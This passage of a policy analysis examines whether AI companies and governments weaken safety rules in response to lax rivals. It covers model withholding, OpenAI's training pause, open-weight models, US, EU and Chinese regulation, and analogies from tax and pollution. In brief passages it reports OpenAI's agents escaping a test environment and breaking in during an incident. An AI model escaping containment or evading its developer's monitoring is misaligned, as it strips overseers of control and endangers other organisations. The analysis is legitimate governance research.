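Foreign governments appear in Anthropic's policy mainly as possible thieves, and the security measures it recommends are meant to stop the most capable attackers from stealing a model. Developers in a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to guard against theft by one another. An agreement that included China could therefore make some expensive precautions less necessary, but those precautions address the risk of theft, not the risk that Chinese companies skip tests.

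Anthropic warned in its May 2026 paper on AI leadership that close Chinese competition would make developers hasty, but it was arguing for chip controls. If lax Chinese safeguards had been the main reason for the February rewrite, Anthropic could easily have said so, and many people in Washington would have sympathised. It was more likely worried about competitors in general, the closest of which were American.

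Chinese companies could still trigger these clauses. If OpenAI wanted to lower its own biological safeguards, it might cite DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has strong results on some biological tests and is vulnerable to jailbreaks. But it would first have to show that the model was above OpenAI's High threshold.

### Companies that held back

In April 2026, two months after rewriting its policy, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

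The new policy doesn't seem to have required Anthropic to restrict the model. Williams and Freund note that the rewrite had removed references to hacking from the policy's list of risks. Anthropic thus acted on a danger that its main safety policy no longer covered, which suggests that written commitments are an imperfect guide to what a company will do.

This restraint is a weak test of how Anthropic responds to careless competitors. The model was well ahead at the skill in question, so the company could hold it back without falling behind. Restricting access also kept competitors from distilling it. The restriction was also temporary, since on June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

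OpenAI slowed development of its unreleased Astra model in the summer of 2026, when the race was closer. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

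On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. The company also began to monitor more of its models' activity, which increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

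OpenAI's pause is better evidence against the claim that companies always match a careless rival. It came within weeks of the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, when the press was reporting that China had caught up. OpenAI's framework contained a clause on less careful competitors, but OpenAI didn't mention using it in its account of the pause. It accepted delays and higher costs for its own research.

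There are reasons not to read too much into the pause. OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, and carrying on as before could have led to another break-in. The framework calls for halting further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed some of the work and continued the rest, though it didn't confirm that Astra was above the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. It has since released GPT-6 Astra.

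The carelessness behind the incident also seems to have had little to do with copying anyone. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company is now rewriting the framework, so the clause on competitors may change or disappear.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by the leading laboratories, backed by government measures that change their incentives. It doesn't present slowing down alone as a long-term solution. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has shown that it will accept a delay of weeks or a couple of months, but neither company has promised to accept a long one while competitors keep going.

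Chinese developers have also shown restraint. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, so it doesn't always copy its least careful competitor.

### How open-weight models weaken other developers' safeguards

A careless competitor can make another company's safeguards less effective even if that company doesn't change them. OpenAI warns in its framework that if another company's dangerous model lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI's own could do less to reduce risk. Open-weight models are the clearest example because users can remove their safeguards.

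Suppose 100 people want an AI's help with a serious cyberattack, and a leading developer's safeguards stop 90 of them. A competitor then publishes an equally capable open-weight model without effective safeguards, and 60 of the 90 switch to it. Seventy people now get help instead of 10. The leading developer's safeguards burden the developer as much as before but now stop only 30 people. Removing them would still increase the danger, because those 30 would get help too. If all 90 had switched, the developer could remove the safeguards without increasing this danger.

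However, the competitor's model is usually less capable, since open-weight models are still some months behind on hacking. Safeguards on a leading model's newest abilities therefore keep most of their value for several months, which gives software companies time to fix flaws. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few American labs soon, so its safeguards may delay this danger more than prevent it.

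This reasoning supports loosening safeguards only on abilities that open-weight models already have. If anyone can download a model that finds simple flaws in websites, a leading developer gains little by refusing to help with the same task. It still has good reason to restrict a newer model that can break into a power company's computer systems. DeepSeek's tiers make a similar distinction.

The argument is much weaker for loss of control. OpenAI isolates and monitors its models partly to stop its own agents from attacking other companies. Those precautions remain just as useful after Moonshot publishes a model with no safeguards, because OpenAI's agents are no less likely to escape. A developer that relaxed its internal monitoring in response to an open-weight release would be adding a danger that didn't already exist.

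Open-weight models also compete for customers. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. When customers switch, American developers have less money for chips and research, which could make them more willing to cut spending on safety.

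But the chairs' report does not give weaker safeguards in Chinese models as a reason, and removing safeguards would do little to close a large price gap. Suppose an American model costs $12 for a job, including $2 for monitoring, and a Chinese model costs $3. Without monitoring, the American model would still cost $10, more than three times as much. The $2 adds 20% to the other $10, which matches OpenAI's estimate for monitoring its own training and research. Monitoring customers might cost less.

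Safeguards are more likely to drive customers away when they block legitimate work. If a security engineer asks Claude Fable 5 to help test her company's defences, it may pass her request to a weaker model, while an open-weight model might try to help. Anthropic could weaken the filter for everyone, but that would also help attackers. It could instead check who she is and give her fuller access, as it did for the organisations that received Mythos Preview. That would win back some customers without loosening the safeguards for unverified users, though small companies and independent researchers might struggle to qualify.

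## Whether governments loosen rules when a rival state does

Since January 2025, American officials have often defended looser AI rules by pointing to China, but that doesn't show that China caused the decisions. A rival's weak rules might change a government's mind, or they might only help it justify something it already wanted to do. To tell which happened, it helps to know whether officials had committed to looser rules before the rival did anything relevant, and whether they were reacting to the rival's weak rules or only to its progress.

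| Decision | Direction | Part played by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Trump repeals Biden's executive order on AI (January 2025) | Looser | None in the decision; a justification afterwards |
| Congress considers and rejects a ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Looser, but failed | Justification |
| The European Commission proposes postponing its rules on high-risk uses (November 2025) | Looser | Possibly a partial cause, with the United States as the laxer rival |
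| Trump orders legal challenges to state AI laws (December 2025) | Looser | Justification |
| California, New York and Illinois adopt laws on frontier models (September 2025 to July 2026) | Stricter | None visible |
| Trump creates a voluntary review of new models (June 2026) | Stricter | Worry about the lead over China delayed the order and may have weakened it |
| The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw two models (June 2026) | Stricter | No sign that a rival's rules mattered |
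| Chinese agencies issue stricter guidance (September 2025 to September 2026) | Stricter | None visible |

### Repeal and override in Washington

Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI order more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. That December, according to The Washington Times (2024), Trump said at a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it on his first day and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In their July 2024 platform, quoted in Fortune (2024), Republicans complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump gave similar reasons in a follow-up order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three days after the repeal. He wrote of keeping America's "global leadership" but named no rival and made no claim about anyone else's rules.

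China featured more in the campaign against state laws. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The ten-year ban is a counterexample, since its supporters cited China and the Senate still removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Trump tried again that December with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He opened it by describing a "race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation". But his three specific complaints about state laws were all domestic: that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, that some laws force ideological bias into models, and that some interfere with commerce between states. He didn't claim in the order that the adversaries had weaker rules.

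Trump came closer to that claim at the signing, but he contradicted himself about China. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*, he said that China "has a central source of approval", and then, "I don't think they have any approval. They just go and build." The second statement describes lax rules, but it is wrong about public chatbots, which companies in China must register before launch. The first is closer to envy of a country where companies deal with one government. Someone who took it seriously would want a single national regulator, which would not necessarily have weaker rules.

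Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order to Limit State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: the order followed months of lobbying by AI companies. By then, companies had been making the China argument for years. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently invoked hostility between countries. Several senators then followed the witnesses in linking unrestricted AI development to American values.

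The order has also done little to weaken rules on catastrophic risks. A leaked draft criticised California's law on frontier models, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the final version names only Colorado's law, which concerns discrimination. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against the Colorado law, according to Pillsbury (2026).

Overriding state laws needn't weaken regulation overall. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June that a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block dangerous models. A company might face stricter rules under that bill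 than it does in California today.

### The review order of May and June 2026

The clearest sign of a rival affecting a decision came on May 21, 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an order creating a voluntary government review of new models. He cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he explained that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

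David Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on the industry's concerns that a voluntary review could become licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". The companies were less hostile than the concerns Sacks passed on suggest, since Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that they broadly supported testing.

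Twelve days later Trump signed almost the same order. The main change, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), was that the government would have up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

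If worry about China explains the whole change, the government lost 12 days and two-thirds of its review period because of it. The shorter period makes some sense for a government that wants to protect a lead. Ninety days is about as long as the lowest estimate of the American lead in late 2026, while 30 days is well below it, and neither would stop a company's researchers from using the model during the review. But Trump was worried about China's progress, and he didn't say that China reviewed its models less. A careful Chinese competitor equally close behind would have given him the same reason to hesitate.

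### Europe's postponement

Europe fits the claim better, although the rival with looser rules may be the United States. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules, arguing that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, saying companies needed more time because the technical standards for complying weren't ready.

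European officials could cite the United States as a competitor with looser rules. Abiri recounts that US Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate. In April, the European Commission published a plan to make the EU a global leader in AI.

American pressure and a wish to catch up may both have contributed, but the missing standards were a real problem and might have led to a postponement anyway. The Commission also left unchanged the duty to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from the largest models. A government that feared losing a race to AGI would have had more reason to relax that duty than rules on hiring or credit scoring.

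### Governments that became stricter

California's governor signed SB 53 two months after the White House declared a race for global dominance. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order against state laws. Neither waited for China to adopt similar laws. But their decisions are weak evidence of how a national government would behave, because governors don't run foreign policy or an army and have less to lose if China overtakes the United States.

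The federal government is a better test, and it tightened control over new models when Chinese competition was close. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the review order to concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's stated reason, that advanced models "introduce new national security considerations". The administration had spent months arguing over whether the danger of cyberattacks outweighed the burden on companies, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Competition with China was available as an argument for looser rules throughout, but it led only to a shorter review.

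Rivalry even helped the government restrict American companies. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models by using export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that some of Trump's supporters wanted to go further, and that Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked Trump to make testing mandatory.

China also became stricter on AI safety while the United States was talking about dominance. The standards committee TC260 published the second version of its safety framework two months after the White House's 2025 AI plan, and a third a year later. In early February 2026, according to AI Safety in China, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. A wave of government warnings about the agent OpenClaw followed. If China had simply been matching the United States, it should have become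 less strict.

This example warrants caution for two reasons. Most of the new Chinese documents are guidance, which places little burden on companies, so Beijing has shown that it will express concern while a rival deregulates, but not that it will accept a large delay. Beijing may also have competitive motives for writing rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that spreading Chinese standards abroad would help Chinese companies export and make it harder for American ones to compete. Competition can therefore lead to more regulation without necessarily improving safety.

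### How alarm spreads

In September 2026, TC260's framework described models breaking out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Chinese scholars also draw on American and European laws. AI Safety in China describes a paper by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University that studied how the United States and the EU regulate open-source AI and proposed a permanent centre in China to assess the risks of such AI. Within the United States, New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois added compulsory audits.

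Caution can spread too, but differently from laxity. A competitor's weak rules put pressure on a government through lost time or money, whereas caution spreads only if a government hears about a danger and believes it. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that a company that discloses a failure makes everyone safer, but suffers the consequences itself and may show attackers where to look. If OpenAI had hidden its accident, Chinese officials would have had one less reason to worry about their own companies' agents.

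Copying another government's rules can also weaken a law, as it did in New York, where the original bill was stricter than the final law. News of a dangerous model doesn't always make a rival cautious. A Chinese general who read about Mythos might conclude that China needed better safeguards or that it should build a similar model.

### Evidence from taxes, pollution and cars

Scholars studied regulatory competition long before AI existed. In 1933 the American judge Louis Brandeis described US states competing to offer companies the least demanding incorporation laws, a race "not of diligence but of laxity". According to the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis, companies move to wherever the rules are cheapest to follow, and governments cut their standards to keep them.

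Corporate tax is a good example of governments responding to rivals. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When the average rate in other countries fell by one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. How much one country's cut affects another's rate depends heavily on the number of competitors. If two countries reacted only to each other at this rate, a lasting ten-point cut by one would lead the other to cut about seven. If all 21 countries gave equal weight to the other 20, the same cut would lead each of the others to cut only about one point, even after they had all responded to one another.

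The evidence on pollution is more mixed. Strict rules can drive industry away, but governments don't always respond by loosening them. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, found that American counties under stricter air-quality rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, relative to other counties, between 1972 and 1987. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the national loss was smaller. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, found that American states adjusted their enforcement to match that of states they competed with for investment, whether those states tightened or loosened theirs.

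The political scientist David Vogel named the spread of stricter rules the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and its market was too large for carmakers to abandon. Once they had designed cleaner cars for California, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress raised national standards towards California's. German carmakers that already met American limits likewise supported stricter ones in Europe. The effect is much stronger for rules about a product than for rules about how a factory makes it, because a government can turn away a car that fails its test.

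AI has something in common with each of these cases:

- As with tax, a few governments watch each other closely, and the main contest has only two. But tax rates are public numbers, whereas nobody can easily see how carefully a foreign company tests its models. Leading developers also can't move abroad as easily as profits can, because they need their chips, power supply and staff.
- As with some pollution, much of the harm would fall on other countries. A state that regulates alone pays the full cost of its caution and gets only part of the benefit.
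- As with cars, developers prefer to sell one product everywhere, so strict rules in a large market can reach foreign companies. The EU's Code of Practice has done this for several American developers but no major Chinese one. A company's use of a model for its own research is more like a factory process, and a foreign regulator has little hold over it.

Loosening may also be hard to spot in the text of a law. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) found that countries lowered labour standards when their competitors did, more by weakening enforcement than by changing the law. An AI regulator could also weaken enforcement by taking longer to investigate or publishing fewer test results, and this might go unnoticed for years.

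### Public opinion and the Chinese threat

Voters don't seem to be pushing American politicians to deregulate. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared seven countries and found the most support for regulation in China, Britain and the United States.

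Americans feel this way even though many think their country is behind in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, although model tests show the United States ahead. About 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats.

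When polls make people choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China, most usually choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a Change Research poll from April 2026, found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But the wording and order of questions affect the answers. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked people whether they wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, both before and after they considered the threat of Chinese leadership. The second time, 33% said yes, apparently 14 points more than the first. The poll had no comparison group that didn't hear about the threat, and some people may have changed their answer because they could tell what the pollster was looking for.

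Randomised experiments are more reliable. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from 2018 in which some Americans read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. This barely changed their views. A warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%. The researchers didn't ask about regulation, and most people in 2018 had never used anything like today's AI.

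A 2020 experiment on antitrust law is closer to the question. Researchers tested several arguments on 2,843 Americans. Support for stronger antitrust laws was 58.7% among those who read only that the government often enforces them against large American companies, and 48.5% among those who also read that the laws could put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones. The argument that antitrust makes the economy more efficient had no effect.

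A similar ten-point drop in support for strict AI rules would matter, but it would leave a small majority in favor if support started at 62%, as it did in a March 2025 Change Research poll. The drop might also be smaller, because AI safety rules protect people from physical harm, while antitrust law mainly protects them from high prices. Neither experiment tested the effect directly by telling a randomly chosen group of participants that China has weak AI rules and then asking all participants how strict American rules should be.

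### What eight decisions can show

There is no good evidence that a rival's lax rules were the main cause of any of the eight decisions, but eight is a small sample. Even if lax rules abroad were the main cause of one in five such decisions, there would be a 17% chance (0.8<sup>8</sup>) of finding no example among eight independent ones. The evidence is weaker still because these decisions weren't independent, since four came from one administration, with many of the same advisers.

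Some effects would also be missing from this list. A senator who drops a bill because she expects colleagues to cite competition with China leaves no public decision to examine. Congress has still passed no law on frontier models, although most Americans want more regulation. Fear of China may be part of the reason, as may lobbying or the ordinary difficulty of passing any bill.

The United States tightened its control over new models in the summer of 2026, just as Chinese models seemed to be catching up. That is evidence against the claim that a close and supposedly laxer rival reliably makes governments loosen their rules. But American models also became much more dangerous in those months, so the government may have felt pressure to loosen its rules but been more alarmed by the danger. A few years in which the gap narrowed and nothing frightening happened would be a better test.
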